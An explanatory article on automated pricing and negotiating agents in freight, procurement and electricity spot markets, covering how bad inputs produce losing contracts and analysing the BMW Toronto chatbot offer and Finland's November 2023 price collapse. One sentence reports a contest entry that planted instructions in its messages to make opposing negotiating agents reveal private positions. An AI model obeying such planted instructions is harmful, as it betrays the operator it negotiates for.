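# Automated pricing agents in spot markets: how bad inputs produce losing contracts, and which safeguards are proposed

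## What does an automated pricing agent do in a spot market, and why is nobody asked before it signs?

A pricing agent is software that sets, offers or negotiates prices for a company or person, called its operator. The operator bears the result of whatever the agent agrees to. Many pricing agents work in spot markets, where people buy and sell at the current price for immediate or near-immediate delivery, such as a truck for tomorrow morning, electricity for the next day, goods in an online shop or crypto-assets. Some agents only suggest a price to an employee. Others send the offer, handle the reply and conclude the contract, and staff find the booking in their records afterwards. If the data behind such a booking were wrong, the operator may owe money on terms that no employee would have accepted.

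### One truckload of freight

A freight broker sells transport to companies with goods to move (shippers) and buys it from trucking companies (carriers). Suppose a shipper will pay a broker $1,000 to find a truck for a load tomorrow, and insurance and paperwork cost the broker $60. The broker gains from hiring any truck that costs less than $940. That figure is the broker's reservation price, the most a buyer can pay without losing money. A seller's reservation price is the least it can accept without losing money, which is $700 for a carrier that would spend $700 on fuel, wages and the drive home. At any price between $700 and $940 both firms gain, and haggling only determines how they split the $240. The carrier is the broker's counterparty, the other side of the contract, and may use an agent of its own.

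Reservation prices change with circumstances. If a second carrier offers the same trip for $850, the broker loses by paying anyone more than $850. If the broker has already promised the truck and would owe the shipper $100 for a missed pickup, paying even $1,000 is better than having no truck. So an agent can only estimate the reservation price from the records and messages that reach it.

### From data feed to binding contract

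Suppose the broker now hands the search to an agent. The work runs through six steps.

1. Data feed. The agent collects the shipper's rate, recent prices on the same lane (the route from one place to another), fuel prices and the number of trucks on offer.
2. Cost estimate. From these it calculates that a truck should cost about $760.
3. Price rule. A rule turns the estimate and the shipper's rate into a bargaining range: open at $680, aim for $760, stop at $800, which keeps the broker a margin of $140.
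4. Offer. The agent emails carriers, or answers one that has asked for $850.
5. Acceptance. The carrier comes down to $790 and the agent agrees.
6. Binding contract. The agent writes the booking into the broker's transport management system, the database from which the firm runs its loads.

Chain (2026), a Nevada start-up, describes its booking agent for freight brokers in similar terms. The agent takes its starting, target and maximum rates from the broker's transport management system, and an employee can also tell it in plain words to book anything up to $800 on a given lane.

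The data feed can itself depend on several agents. To price a shipment out of Shanghai, C.H. Robinson, a large American freight broker, has one agent work out which of the city's two ports the shipper means. Another checks the terminals' websites every day and scans emails for fee notices, because 43 terminals charge different fees and keep changing them. If that agent misread a notice, the wrong fee would go into the quote without a person having entered it.

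A manager could check the feed, approve the price rule, read each offer before it goes out, or confirm each deal before it binds. How late a person can step in depends on who acts last. In the truckload example above, the agent accepts the carrier's price, so an employee could intervene just before step 5. The freight platform behind Transporeon's *Autonomous Procurement for shippers* reverses the order. The software sends a carrier an offer, the carrier accepts with one click, and the system assigns the shipment at once, so the operator's last chance to intervene is before the offer goes out. In an electricity auction, the last chance is at gate closure, after which bidders can no longer change their bids. The exchange then calculates the price, and the result binds them.

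### Fixed rules, statistics and language models

A fixed-rule repricer applies a formula that a person wrote. An online shop might set it to price a kettle one cent below the cheapest rival listing but never under $12. It uses only rivals' listed prices, the shop's own cost and perhaps its stock. ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators, similarly describes algorithmic trading as the use of computer programs that execute trades automatically on pre-defined instructions, often faster and in greater volume than people could.

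A statistical pricing engine estimates the right price from past data. Transporeon's engine forecasts the rate for each carrier from market data, earlier shipments and that carrier's behaviour, and adjusts its offers as carriers respond. An employee who doubts a repricer's output can redo the sum, but a statistical engine's calculation is usually too long to redo.

A language-model negotiator reads and writes ordinary messages. Before it replies to a carrier, Chain's agent looks up the carrier's other offers, past rates on the lane and every competing bid on the load. It must also read the carrier's messages, so the counterparty supplies some of its input. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, that any statement can in principle serve as input to such a system, and that the party it acts for cannot specify every unusual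 case in advance. Counterparties can exploit this. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes a contest among negotiating agents in which one successful entry got opposing agents to reveal their private positions by planting instructions in its messages.

Working systems often combine these designs. When a customer emails C.H. Robinson for a truckload price, a language model reads the email and a separate engine sets the price, according to FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson leveraging AI tools to answer email requests for quotes*. Such a system can misread the request, or misprice one it has read correctly. Pactum, whose software negotiates with suppliers for large companies, has used a chatbot that follows something close to fixed rules. In *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, a 2023 study in MIT Sloan Management Review, buyers first define the trade-offs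 they would accept, such as a discount in return for earlier payment. The chatbot then offers the supplier alternatives without further involvement from the buyer. The study calls the outcomes deterministic and concludes that this eliminates surprises. That holds only if the inputs are right, because a deterministic rule that starts from a wrong benchmark price will produce the same wrong offer every time.

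### What companies have deployed

The clearest cases come from road freight, though nearly all the figures come from firms that sell the software. Chain launched its agent in June 2026 to customers in an early-access programme. The agent books loads on its own if the price is within the broker's limits, and passes the rest to staff. Kevin Coomes, Chain's chief revenue officer, says in FreightWaves' *AI booking agent aims to give freight brokers an 'Iron Man suit'* that customers generally keep people on high-value and hazardous loads, and that early use focuses on automating 20% to 40% of routine ones. He adds that carriers mostly think they are dealing with their usual broker. Transporeon claims that 80% of its customers' spot volume runs without a planner, and reports 84% for one customer, the Pfeifer Group. It also sells a mode in which the software only collects quotes and a person awards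 the load.

project44 (2026), which sells logistics software, lets its procurement agent negotiate renewals alone within approved limits, but for spot loads and new carriers the agent only analyses and recommends. Chain and project44 announced their products four months apart, but Chain automates the routine spot bookings that project44 leaves to people. The 4.1% cut in freight spending that project44 claims from early deployments is therefore weak evidence about agents that contract alone on the spot market.

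C.H. Robinson's agents work on the selling side. In Fortune's *AI is handling 100% of C.H. Robinson's customer quotes* (2026), chief executive Dave Bozeman says software now answers every quote request in 31 seconds, whereas employees used to answer about 60% of them and could take up to 20 minutes. For ocean and air cargo, the company counts more than 80,000 automated quotes to over 3,600 customers. Customers can decline a quote, so the number of contracts is smaller. In FreightWaves' *HwyHaul marks 7 years with AI-powered leap toward autonomous freight*, the digital broker Hwy Haul says AI agents "manage" 75% of its loads. That figure is even harder to interpret because the agents' duties include dispatch and monitoring as well as booking.

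Walmart is the best-known user of negotiation software, though much of what its agents negotiate is outside the spot market. *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* (Fox Business) reported that by 2023 the retailer was using Pactum's chatbot for smaller contracts, for equipment it uses rather than goods it sells. Pactum put the average saving at 3%, while MIT Sloan Management Review gives 7% to 10%. In *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, Revilla and Saenz (2025) report that AI also negotiates replenishment terms with suppliers for low-margin items that Walmart buys often, and that no person approves those terms.

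Maersk, the Danish shipping company, uses Pactum's software closer to the spot market, to hire trucks for inland transport. Pactum's co-founder Martin Rand explains in FreightWaves' *Pactum using AI to revolutionize shipping contract negotiations* that the software approaches local truckers a couple of weeks before a ship reaches port. Accounts differ on whether a person approves the deals. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, describes a fully autonomous process in which 96% of carriers reached agreement without human intervention, at rates 22% below those human negotiators obtained. Revilla and Saenz write that a human expert at Maersk approves the final agreement. Their account probably deserves more weight, since it draws on more than six years of research into automated negotiation. The 96% figure also appears in Pactum's *a top 5 global logistics company achieves 29% lower trucking route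 rates*, a marketing text about an unnamed customer, which gives the saving as 29% against existing rates. PYMNTS says the terms that Walmart's and Maersk's negotiators reach are binding, which is consistent with either account.

In electricity, automation is older and more widespread. EPEX SPOT, an exchange based in Paris, runs auctions for next-day power and a market for same-day trades. In August 2023, 83% of its orders came through API applications, which are programs that connect directly to the exchange, according to S&P Global's *Power markets boost algorithmic trading amid changing sector dynamics* (2023). Traders will have placed some of those orders by pressing a button, so the share decided by software alone must be lower. ACM, the Dutch regulator, has since found a strong increase in algorithmic trading on the energy market. It concluded in December 2025 that traders had reduced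 the risks but still had improvements to make.

### Why companies drop the review

For many of these contracts the realistic alternative to an unreviewed deal is no negotiation at all. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues explain in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* that hiring more buyers to negotiate with them would have cost more than it brought in. Jacob Gorm Larsen, then head of digital procurement at Maersk, told Fortune (2021) that spot contracts would never be worth a human team's time. C.H. Robinson's staff likewise used to leave some requests unanswered.

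Even a quick review of each price is expensive at high volume. C.H. Robinson receives over 11,000 emails a day asking for truckload prices. Checking each for three minutes would take 550 hours a day, or about 69 eight-hour shifts. At $40 an hour, each check would cost $2. If a bad contract loses $150, checking saves money only when more than one contract in 75 is bad, even if the reviewer catches every bad one.

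The weakness in that calculation is that a firm has to guess how often contracts go bad. Contracts that draw on the same data can fail together, so a firm may see no losses for a year and then a hundred in an afternoon. The firm can therefore learn little about the risk from a year without losses. Liang and Xu (2026) make a related observation about procurement in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*: automation multiplies systematic errors across transactions just as it multiplies gains.

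Time is the other constraint, because spot prices rise as trucks run out. Mark Albrecht, C.H. Robinson's vice president for AI, argues in a Microsoft customer story that a shipper who gets a quote sooner is less likely to pay a premium. He has a product to promote, but the mechanism is plausible. The logistics company H.Essers, a Transporeon customer, reports an average of 15 minutes from offer to acceptance. Jaekel's *Negotiations Get AI Boost To Combat Market Volatility* reports Pactum's 2022 claim that its software completed a typical short-term freight negotiation in two minutes. If an employee takes ten minutes to get to an approval request, someone else may have booked the truck.

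Electricity auctions leave more time for review, but bids are due by a fixed deadline. Bidders want to use the latest weather and demand forecasts, and those forecasts get older with every minute spent on review. The work has also grown because EPEX SPOT's next-day auction switched from hourly to 15-minute prices on 30 September 2025 (Energy Connects, *European Power Gets Biggest Shakeup in Years With 15-Minute Trades*, 2025). A full day now has 96 prices instead of 24.

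### When a contract is against the operator's interest

A contract is against the operator's interest when the operator buys above its true reservation price or sells below it. Liang and Xu, who had language models negotiate supply contracts with one another, apply almost the same test when they count contracts that leave one party with a negative profit. If the broker pays $790 to a carrier that would have taken $720, it has bargained badly, but the contract is not against its interest because it still gains $150.

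The agent works only from an estimate of the broker's true reservation price. Suppose a clerk mistyped the shipper's rate, and the shipper will pay only $700. The broker's true reservation price is then $640, but the agent still treats $800 as its limit. It books the truck at $790 and loses the broker $150 while following every instruction. The mistyped rate is a corrupted input, meaning any data or message reaching the agent that is false, stale, missing, mislabelled or manipulated, whether by accident or on purpose. Other examples are last month's fuel price, a blank field that the software reads as zero, a rate in euros under a dollar heading, and a rival bid that the carrier made up.

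## How does one wrong input become a series of losing contracts?

The clerk's mistyped rate cost the broker $150 on one truck. That booking does not correct the record, so the agent will use the same rate for every later load from the shipper until someone notices. The total loss therefore depends on the size of the typing error, who accepts the agent's wrong prices, and how long the agent keeps offering them.

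### What a cost-plus rule does with a bad number

A cost-plus rule adds a percentage to the seller's total costs. Suppose the broker uses one with a 5% markup to quote prices to shippers. For a 400-mile trip, it expects to pay $800 for the truck ($2 a mile), $150 in fuel surcharge and $50 for insurance and paperwork. The total is $1,000, so the broker quotes $1,050, while the nearest rival asks $1,060. The table shows the quotes the same rule produces when one input is wrong.

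| Input | Estimated cost | Quote | True cost | Result if the shipper accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | $1,000 | $1,050 | $1,000 | Gain of $50 |
| Wrong unit: 400 miles read as 400 kilometres | $697 | $732 | $1,000 | Loss of $268 |
| Stale feed: trucks now cost $2.25 a mile | $1,000 | $1,050 | $1,100 | Loss of $50 |
| Missing value: blank fuel surcharge read as zero | $850 | $892.50 | $1,000 | Loss of $107.50 |
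| Wrong sign: surcharge entered as −$150 | $700 | $735 | $1,000 | Loss of $265 |
| Duplicate record: surcharge counted twice | $1,150 | $1,207.50 | $1,000 | Gain of $207.50, but the rival is cheaper |
| Wrong field: $600 truck price from another lane | $800 | $840 | $1,000 | Loss of $160 |

The 5% covers the broker only if the cost estimate is less than about 4.8% too low. Unit and scale errors are usually much larger. In April 2023 the Vietnamese website of ANA, a Japanese airline, applied a wrong currency conversion. Fortune (2023) reported a fare of $890 for a first-class round trip from Jakarta to the Caribbean, which normally costs nearly 20 times as much. A spokesperson first said that ANA would honour the tickets. The following week the airline cancelled them, refunded everyone and traced the error to a fare-quote system supplied by the technology company Amadeus, according to The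 Star's *Airline cancels passengers’ RM44,610 business class tickets sold in error for RM1,338* (2023).

United Airlines had a similar problem in 2015. A software supplier applied the wrong exchange rate, and customers found they could get low fares by giving Denmark as their country. Motherboard reported that United voided several thousand bookings. United had filed its own fares correctly, so a check of its fare list would not have caught the error. These were not spot sales, since airlines sell most seats well before departure, but the websites also quoted and sold fares without an employee looking at each one. Scale errors can be larger still. In November 2023, a thousandfold error in a wind forecast collapsed Finland's power price.

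A stale feed supplies a number that was correct when it was recorded, so it loses a seller money only if costs have since risen. In freight, that happens on days when trucks are scarce. By then rivals with fresher data have raised their quotes, so the stale quote is more likely to be the cheapest. Late data can also prompt an unnecessary purchase. In a Mondaq article about supply-chain agents, the law firm Foley & Lardner imagines one that mistakes a data lag for a late shipment and pays for air freight, only for the original shipment to arrive on time.

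Databases mark a blank entry as null, meaning no value exists, and software that adds up costs may treat the null as zero. If the truck price were missing instead of the surcharge, the quote would fall to $210 and most employees would notice the error at once. The missing surcharge is harder to catch because $892.50 looks like an ordinary low price.

When an input is missing or implausible, an agent that fails closed stops offering or falls back to a safe preset offer, while one that fails open carries on. One costly example of failing open involved an agent that reconciled anomalies in a financial-services company's ledger, rather than a pricing agent. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), the agent fell into a loop and made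 more than 15,000 paid requests to other software in under an hour, running up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupting live business transactions.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives a corrupted null value as the cause. The tool that should have formatted the record failed, and the agent kept retrying. Help Net Security mentions the loop but not the null value, so that detail comes only from Churchill, who runs a company that uses such agents and attributes it to the Mandiant report.

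Entering a $150 charge as a credit lowers the estimate by $300, twice the error from leaving the charge out. A duplicated cost raises the quote and drives customers away, while a duplicated discount lowers it. Duplicates can be worse for an agent that buys. If one load appears twice in the database, the agent may hire two trucks at normal prices, and both will pass a check on price alone. Foley & Lardner describe a comparable scenario in which duplicated demand data cause an agent to order too much stock, leaving the manufacturer with storage costs, write-downs and disputes over cancelling the orders. The firm presents these scenarios as warnings, not as reports of actual incidents.

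A correct number in the wrong field is often the hardest error to spot, because the number itself is valid. The $600 in the table, for example, is a real price for a truck on another lane.

### The BMW Toronto buy-back

A Toronto car dealer based an offer on a number of this kind, in a case that reached the press in June 2026. Zack Giacomelli had bought a used 2021 BMW X3 from BMW Toronto in 2023. The car developed serious problems, and while it was back at the dealer for repair, he asked whether the dealer would buy it from him. According to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, which draws on a CBC News report, a text message from "Quinn from BMW Toronto" confirmed how much Giacomelli still owed on his car loan. Quinn then offered him exactly that amount, C$27,162.79. He asked for C$28,500 to see what would happen. Quinn replied that the figure seemed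 reasonable and that "the team" would consider it, and added, "Let's lock in today at 3:30."

A sales representative then phoned to withdraw the offer, saying that Quinn was a chatbot and had made a mistake. The dealer's real offer was $20,000. Giacomelli had not known that he was dealing with software. After CBC contacted the dealer, the dealer reinstated the $27,162.79 offer, and he accepted. BMW Toronto paid about $7,160 more than it had intended. The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* gives the overpayment in US dollars.

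Sales manager Scott Shadbolt told CBC that an employee's miscommunication had caused the chatbot to treat the loan payoff as the dealer's offer. He said the dealer had set Quinn up only to relay employees' offers, never to negotiate, but Quinn's encouraging reply to the $28,500 counteroffer doesn't fit that description well. Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* attributes the mistake to the software, which treated the loan balance as the price the dealer should pay. If Shadbolt is right, the input was already wrong when it reached the chatbot, whereas in Carscoops' account the chatbot may have had the right figure and misinterpreted it. Both accounts rely on what the dealer told CBC, so the public record doesn't settle which is correct.

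Either way, the figure was accurate to the cent and believable for a five-year-old BMW. Comparing it with the car's market value would have exposed the error. Todd Phillips, editor of Canadian Auto Dealer, writes in *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) that anyone with basic used-car experience might have caught it, but that the dealer had apparently let the system send a firm offer without an adequate human check. BMW Toronto now has employees present all buy-back offers.

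Suppose the chatbot had made the same mistake with two other customers who own identical cars, each worth $20,000. One owes $13,000 on the loan and the other owes $27,000, so the chatbot offers them those amounts. The offers average $20,000, which is the right price, but the first owner refuses and the second accepts, so the dealer loses $7,000 on the one car it buys.

### Customers accept the errors that favour them

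The people who accept an offer tend to be those for whom it is too generous, which economists call adverse selection. In auctions, this is called the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

The freight example shows how selection turns errors that average out to zero into losses. The true cost is again $1,000, the agent adds 5%, and the rival asks $1,060. This time, the agent's cost estimate is 10% too low or 10% too high with equal chance, so it quotes $945 (900 × 1.05) or $1,155 (1,100 × 1.05). The average estimate is $1,000 and the average quote is $1,050, the same as with perfect data. But shippers who receive the $1,155 quote go to the rival, while those who receive the $945 quote accept, so the broker loses $55 on every contract it wins.

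Meanwhile, the agent's own records show a cost of $900 and a profit of $45 for each of those trips. The loss appears only when someone compares the $900 estimate with what the broker paid for the truck.

The broker loses money because shippers tend to accept the quotes that are too low and reject the ones that are too high. If they accepted every quote, the broker would lose $55 on half the trips and gain $155 on the other half, an average gain of $50, the same as with perfect data. The broker breaks even if about 35% of the shippers who receive the high quote accept it (55 ÷ 155). A seller with loyal customers can therefore survive errors that would ruin a seller whose customers compare every price, and customers in spot markets are closer to the second kind.

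Adding a larger percentage helps, but the broker still earns less than it would with accurate costs. With 15% added, the quotes become $1,035 and $1,265. The broker wins only at $1,035 and gains $35 each time, which averages $17.50 per request, compared with $50 if it knew its costs exactly and added 5%. If someone later corrected the cost data but left the 15% in place, the quote would be $1,150 and the broker would win nothing.

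People are bad at allowing for this selection. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) revisits a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which participants bid for a company whose value only the seller knew. The company was always worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer as to the seller. In one version, its value to the seller was equally likely to be anything from 1.50 to 6.00, with an average of 3.75. A buyer who ignores selection expects the company to be worth 5.63 to her (1.5 × 3.75), so her best bid appears to be 3.56. But the seller accepts 3.56 only if the company is worth less than that to him. The companies she can buy at that price are worth an average of 2.53 to the seller and 3.80 to her, so she earns about 0.23 per purchase instead of the 2.06 she expected. The best bid when selection is taken into account is 3.00, but the participants bid even more than 3.56.

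In another version the values ran from 0.50 to 1.00, and the same neglect of selection made people bid too little. The best bid was 1.00, a buyer who ignored selection would bid 0.81, and the participants bid less than that. Telling an agent to bid lower therefore won't fix the problem in every market.

Language models make the mistake too. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), models bid against one another for an item that was worth the same to all of them, but whose value each could only estimate. Winners who paid their own bid lost money on average at every number of bidders tested. Those who paid only the second-highest bid earned an average of 1.30 with four bidders and roughly nothing with five, and clear losses began at six. More rivals make the winner's curse worse because the highest of many estimates is likely to be further above the true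 value. Ordinary imprecision in the estimates was enough to cause these losses, without any corrupted data. The auctions were simulated, however, and newer models may correct for selection better.

Testing a pricing engine on past data does not guarantee that it will avoid these losses. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical counterexample in which a model predicts past outcomes almost perfectly, yet the gain it predicts for the optimiser's chosen option is entirely illusory. The optimiser picks the option with the best prediction, and the model is much less accurate there than on the historical data. The optimiser makes this selection itself, with no customer involved. A freight agent choosing among 100 loads could make the same mistake, because taking the load with the highest predicted profit tends to select the one whose fuel surcharge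 is missing.

### What an undetected error costs

The operator's exposure, meaning the total it stands to lose before someone stops the agent, is roughly:

exposure = contracts per hour × hours until stopped × mean loss per contract

Suppose 40 shippers an hour ask the broker for a quote and half receive the $945 price. The broker wins 20 contracts an hour and loses $55 on each. If an employee stops the agent after six hours, the broker loses 20 × 6 × $55 = $6,600. Stopping it after one hour would cut the loss to $1,100. Better data would save as much over six hours only if it reduced the loss per contract from $55 to about $9.

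Volume matters as much as the size of each loss. The ledger agent's requests cost only about $3.33 each, but it made 15,000 of them. If one in ten of C.H. Robinson's 11,000 daily price requests led to a contract with a $55 loss, the losses would total $60,500 a day.

A large error can cost less than a small one because people notice it sooner. If the missing truck price produces quotes of $210, the broker loses $790 on each contract. At 20 contracts an hour, an employee who catches this within 15 minutes limits the loss to $3,950. With the stale feed in the table, the broker loses only $50 per contract, and the quotes look normal. If nobody notices for a 50-hour working week, the broker loses $50,000.

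The formula counts contracts made, but an operator can sometimes get out of them. Contract law determines whether the operator is bound. ANA and United cancelled their tickets and refunded the money, while BMW Toronto caught its error after a single offer and still paid in full.

The number of contracts per hour can also increase. News of both airlines' low fares spread on social media and brought in more buyers. If the broker's 20 contracts an hour doubled every hour, after six hours it would have 1,260 contracts and a loss of $69,300, more than ten times the $6,600 that the simple formula gives. The sixth hour alone would account for $35,200 of the larger loss.

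## How did one wrong wind forecast collapse Finland's power price in November 2023?

On Thursday 23 November 2023, Kinect Energy, an energy company owned by World Kinect Corporation, sold about half of Finland's electricity for the next day, though it had almost none of that power. Someone's mistake had multiplied a wind farm's output forecast by a thousand, and a trader submitted the resulting bid unaware of the error. The bad forecast therefore led to a binding contract through a person, rather than through an agent acting alone, and cost the company tens of millions of euros.

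### How the auction sets a price

In a day-ahead auction, sellers and buyers submit orders for each hour of the next day until gate closure at noon Central European Time (CET). Software ranks the sellers' offers from cheapest to most expensive and accepts them until it has covered the demand. The last offer it needs sets the price for everyone in the zone, and Finland is a single zone. If buyers want 11,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) between three and four in the afternoon, and the last offer needed is €60 per MWh, every seller receives €60, including those who offered to sell for less. The price can also fall below zero, so that sellers pay buyers to take the power. Some plant operators accept this for a few hours because stopping and restarting would cost them more. In 2023 the price had to stay between −€500 and €4,000 per MWh.

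Kinect offered its power at −€500, so it would sell at any price the auction could produce. The auction software accepts such offers first. In an hour when Finland needs 11,000 MWh, Kinect's 5,787 MWh leaves only about 5,200 MWh for other sellers to supply, plus whatever the cables can carry to neighbouring countries. The plant that offered power at €60 is no longer needed, nor are many cheaper ones.

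### The two days by the clock

Kinect's usual trader for Friday deliveries was away that Thursday, so a stand-in did the work. Suomenmaa's *Onko tässä mennyt kilowatit ja megawatit sekaisin?* summarises the account Kinect later gave the Finnish energy regulator, Energiavirasto. The company had intended to buy electricity for Friday, but because of the inflated forecast, the stand-in offered an average of 5,787 megawatts (MW) for sale in every hour. Nobody has published the time the order arrived. Nord Pool, the exchange that received it, declined to tell journalists the time and referred them to Kinect, which did not answer.

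The results came out early on Thursday afternoon. According to Reuters, the Finnish price for Friday averaged −€203.40 per MWh, and every hour from 14:00 CET to midnight was priced at −€500, so the other 14 hours must have averaged about €8.50. Bloomberg's *Trader error causes huge plunge in Finnish power prices* (2023) reported an average of €35.28 for the whole Nordic region. Gert Ove Mollestad, an editor at the energy news service Montel, recalls on its podcast *Finland's Black Friday* that his newsroom could not believe the numbers and asked Nord Pool whether they were right. Nord Pool confirmed that the prices were final.

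Within hours, Nord Pool announced in *Regarding market results in Finland for the delivery day 24.11.2023* (2023) that a participant had made an incorrect bid and oversold by 5,787 MW an hour. The notice's web address carries the time stamp 15:51.

By then the error had become a physical problem, because power plants run according to the auction's results. Kinect's sale of nonexistent output had displaced real plants. Pontus de Mare of Svenska kraftnät, which runs Sweden's grid, told Bloomberg that buyers had "bought something that doesn't exist". The results also scheduled Finland to export power to Sweden and Estonia on Friday. The Finnish government later warned that if the displaced plants had stayed off in line with the auction, the country would have had a huge shortage of electricity for half the day.

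The remedy was the intraday market, where companies trade power between the auction and shortly before delivery. At 20:04 Finnish time (19:04 CET), the national grid operator Fingrid published *Electricity trading error results in exceptionally low prices* (2023), asking producers to offer their plants again on the intraday market and households to use no more power than on a normal Friday. Fingrid also stopped intraday trades from Finland towards Sweden and prepared to buy power itself. About two hours later, according to the time stamp, Nord Pool published *Intraday regarding market results in Finland for the delivery day 24.11.2023* (2023), urging all members to trade. Kinect had started buying back what it had sold.

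Kinect told the regulator that it managed to buy almost all the power it needed. Argus Media's *Finland probes investigation into bidding error* (2023) counted 108.1 gigawatt-hours of intraday trades for Friday delivery before the day had ended, compared with 9.5 for Thursday. Fingrid's *Electricity market disruption over, production and consumption in balance* (2023) declared the disruption over at 16:01 on Friday, an hour into the period priced at −€500.

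Households with contracts tied to the exchange price were being paid to use electricity, and they ignored the request to behave normally. Maarit Uusitalo, who manages market design at Fingrid, said on Montel's podcast that consumption jumped by about 1,000 MW when the price reached −€500. Finnish demand that day was the highest of the year up to then. Some local fuses blew, but the national system handled the load.

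### What the mistake cost Kinect

Over 24 hours, 5,787 MW comes to 138,888 MWh. At an average price of −€203.40 per MWh, Kinect had to pay about €28.2 million for others to take this power. It also had to obtain the power. Finland's note to other EU governments, *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (Council of the European Union, 2023), put offers on the intraday market at roughly €70 to €80 per MWh. Buying 138,888 MWh at those prices costs €9.7 million to €11.1 million, for a total of €38 million to €39.4 million. On the Friday, Argus calculated a total of €36.7 million using the intraday prices it had seen, which ranged from €23 to €77 per MWh.

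Most of the loss came from the effect of Kinect's own bid on the price. Forecasters had expected about €60 per MWh for Friday. If Kinect could have sold its nonexistent power at €60 and bought it back at €70 to €80, it would have lost only €1.4 million to €2.8 million. A very large order in an auction worsens the price its sender gets on every unit, so the loss grows faster than the volume, whereas the freight broker's bad quotes each lose about the same amount however many there are. Stopping a freight agent also limits the damage, but discovering Kinect's error quickly that afternoon would not have done the same, because one submission had already created 24 hours of obligations.

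Press reports put the loss higher, with Suomenmaa giving a figure of about €50 million. Riku Merikoski, an analyst at the energy company Axpo, said on the podcast that Kinect had announced a loss of $50 million to $55 million. At the exchange rate in Bloomberg's report, that is about €46 million to €51 million, roughly €7 million to €13 million more than the simple calculation gives.

Part of the gap may come from the timing of the sales. The calculation assumes that Kinect sold 5,787 MW in every hour, but that figure is an average, and wind forecasts vary over a day. If Kinect sold 1,000 MW more than the average in each of the ten hours at −€500, and correspondingly less in the others, its loss would be €5.1 million larger. The calculation also leaves out the electricity that Kinect had originally meant to buy for Friday. Kinect still needed that power and may have paid more for it on the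 intraday market than in a normal auction. Trading fees are also left out, as are the charges a company owes the grid operator for power it has sold but not delivered.

However, Kinect may have sold less power in the most expensive hours than it offered. When the price is at its floor, sellers may offer more than buyers will take, and Uusitalo mentioned that the auction had left some sellers' offers partly unfilled. Nord Pool's notice gives 5,787 MW as the volume oversold, while Finland's note gives the same figure as the volume offered, so it is unclear from the public record whether Kinect's offer was completely filled.

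The loss could have been far larger. Producers knew that Kinect had to buy, and intraday prices could legally rise to nearly €10,000 per MWh. The Finnish government credits producers with not exploiting this. Even at €1,000 per MWh, the buy-back would have cost €139 million. Together with the €28.2 million from the auction, that is about equal to the 2023 turnover of Kinect Energy Sweden, the company that Energiavirasto later pursued. Finland had feared that the firm would abandon its commitments, according to the country's note to the Council of the European Union.

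Other companies lost money too. Merikoski had heard estimates of a couple of tens of millions for Swedish producers, and thought Finnish producers had lost a similar amount. Electricity retailers also lost money, because their customers used far more power than forecast. He could "very easily believe" the total was well above 100 million. These are one analyst's impressions from the week after the event, and nobody seems to have published a proper count. He also pointed to other payments affected by a price everyone knew was wrong, including financial contracts that settle against the auction price and Finnish wind subsidies, which rise when the quarterly average price falls.

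### Why nothing stopped the bid

Kinect first blamed an "internal system error", Bloomberg reported. It later told the regulator, Energiavirasto, that a human error had inflated the forecast and that a run of unlucky and exceptional circumstances followed. Energiavirasto released this account only after removing details that Kinect regarded as business secrets, including exactly how the error arose. Without them, it is impossible to tell how much of the process between forecast and bid was automatic.

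Pekka Salomaa, a director at the trade association Finnish Energy, wondered whether somebody had confused kilowatts with megawatts. That would explain a factor of exactly 1,000, but it is a guess. Units of power are easy to get wrong, and MTV Uutiset had to correct them in its own article about the mistake.

Salomaa noted that all of Finland's wind turbines together had produced at most just under 6,000 MW that winter, so no single wind farm could plausibly have produced the inflated figure of 5,787 MW. A thousandth of that, about 5.8 MW, is plausible for a small wind farm. The bid was also about 100 times the normal size, by the Finnish government's estimate, and it turned a planned purchase into a sale. Any of these comparisons would have exposed the error without specialist software. The stand-in evidently made none of them, or did not act on the result. Having a person submit the bid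 gave Kinect a chance to catch the mistake only if that person knew roughly what the bid should look like.

Nord Pool also had a chance to catch the error. By Mollestad's account of what its chief executive told Montel, the exchange's system flagged the bid as an outlier with a red alarm, but staff did not notice in time. Nord Pool normally contacts a customer whose bid differs greatly from the previous day's, but this time it did not. Norway's energy regulator, NVE-RME, recalled in its *Request for information* (2023), a letter sent a week after the auction, that Nord Pool had already described its reasonability check, which compares orders with those of earlier days, at a meeting in June 2023.

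How serious this failure was depends partly on the bid's submission time, which is missing. Staff had three hours to phone Kinect before gate closure if the bid came in at nine in the morning, but almost no time if it came in at 11:59, although even then they could have raised the alarm before the results came out.

After publication, Fingrid asked Nord Pool to run the auction again. Nord Pool did not, and its spokesperson told Reuters that it was up to the participant to resolve the problem. Uusitalo criticized this outcome but explained that Nord Pool cannot recalculate Finland's price alone, because the European exchanges pool their orders in one joint calculation that also determines the flows between countries. By her rough count, the calculation involves 40 grid operators and 15 exchanges. They had no procedure for removing a wrong order, and the Nordic countries had no procedure for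 a second auction.

Merikoski disagreed. He argued that stock exchanges cancel mistaken trades, and that even a five-hour delay in publishing the prices would have been trivial compared with the harm. He and Uusitalo both thought the exchanges should have acted before publication, when the case against reopening an auction is much weaker. Once everyone has seen the result, that case is reasonable, because a trader who dislikes the price has a reason to claim a mistake.

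Merikoski also thought Finland had been lucky that the mistake was a sale. If Kinect had offered to buy 5,787 MW at any price, the auction price could have risen to its upper limit of €4,000 per MWh. Ten hours at that price would have cost Kinect €231 million before it resold any of the power, and Finnish households would have faced the same price in winter.

### When orders are missing instead of wrong

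The same European auction did stop and restart seven months later, on 25 June 2024, when technical problems at one exchange kept its orders out of the joint calculation. Nord Pool, whose orders arrived normally, published a timeline the next day.

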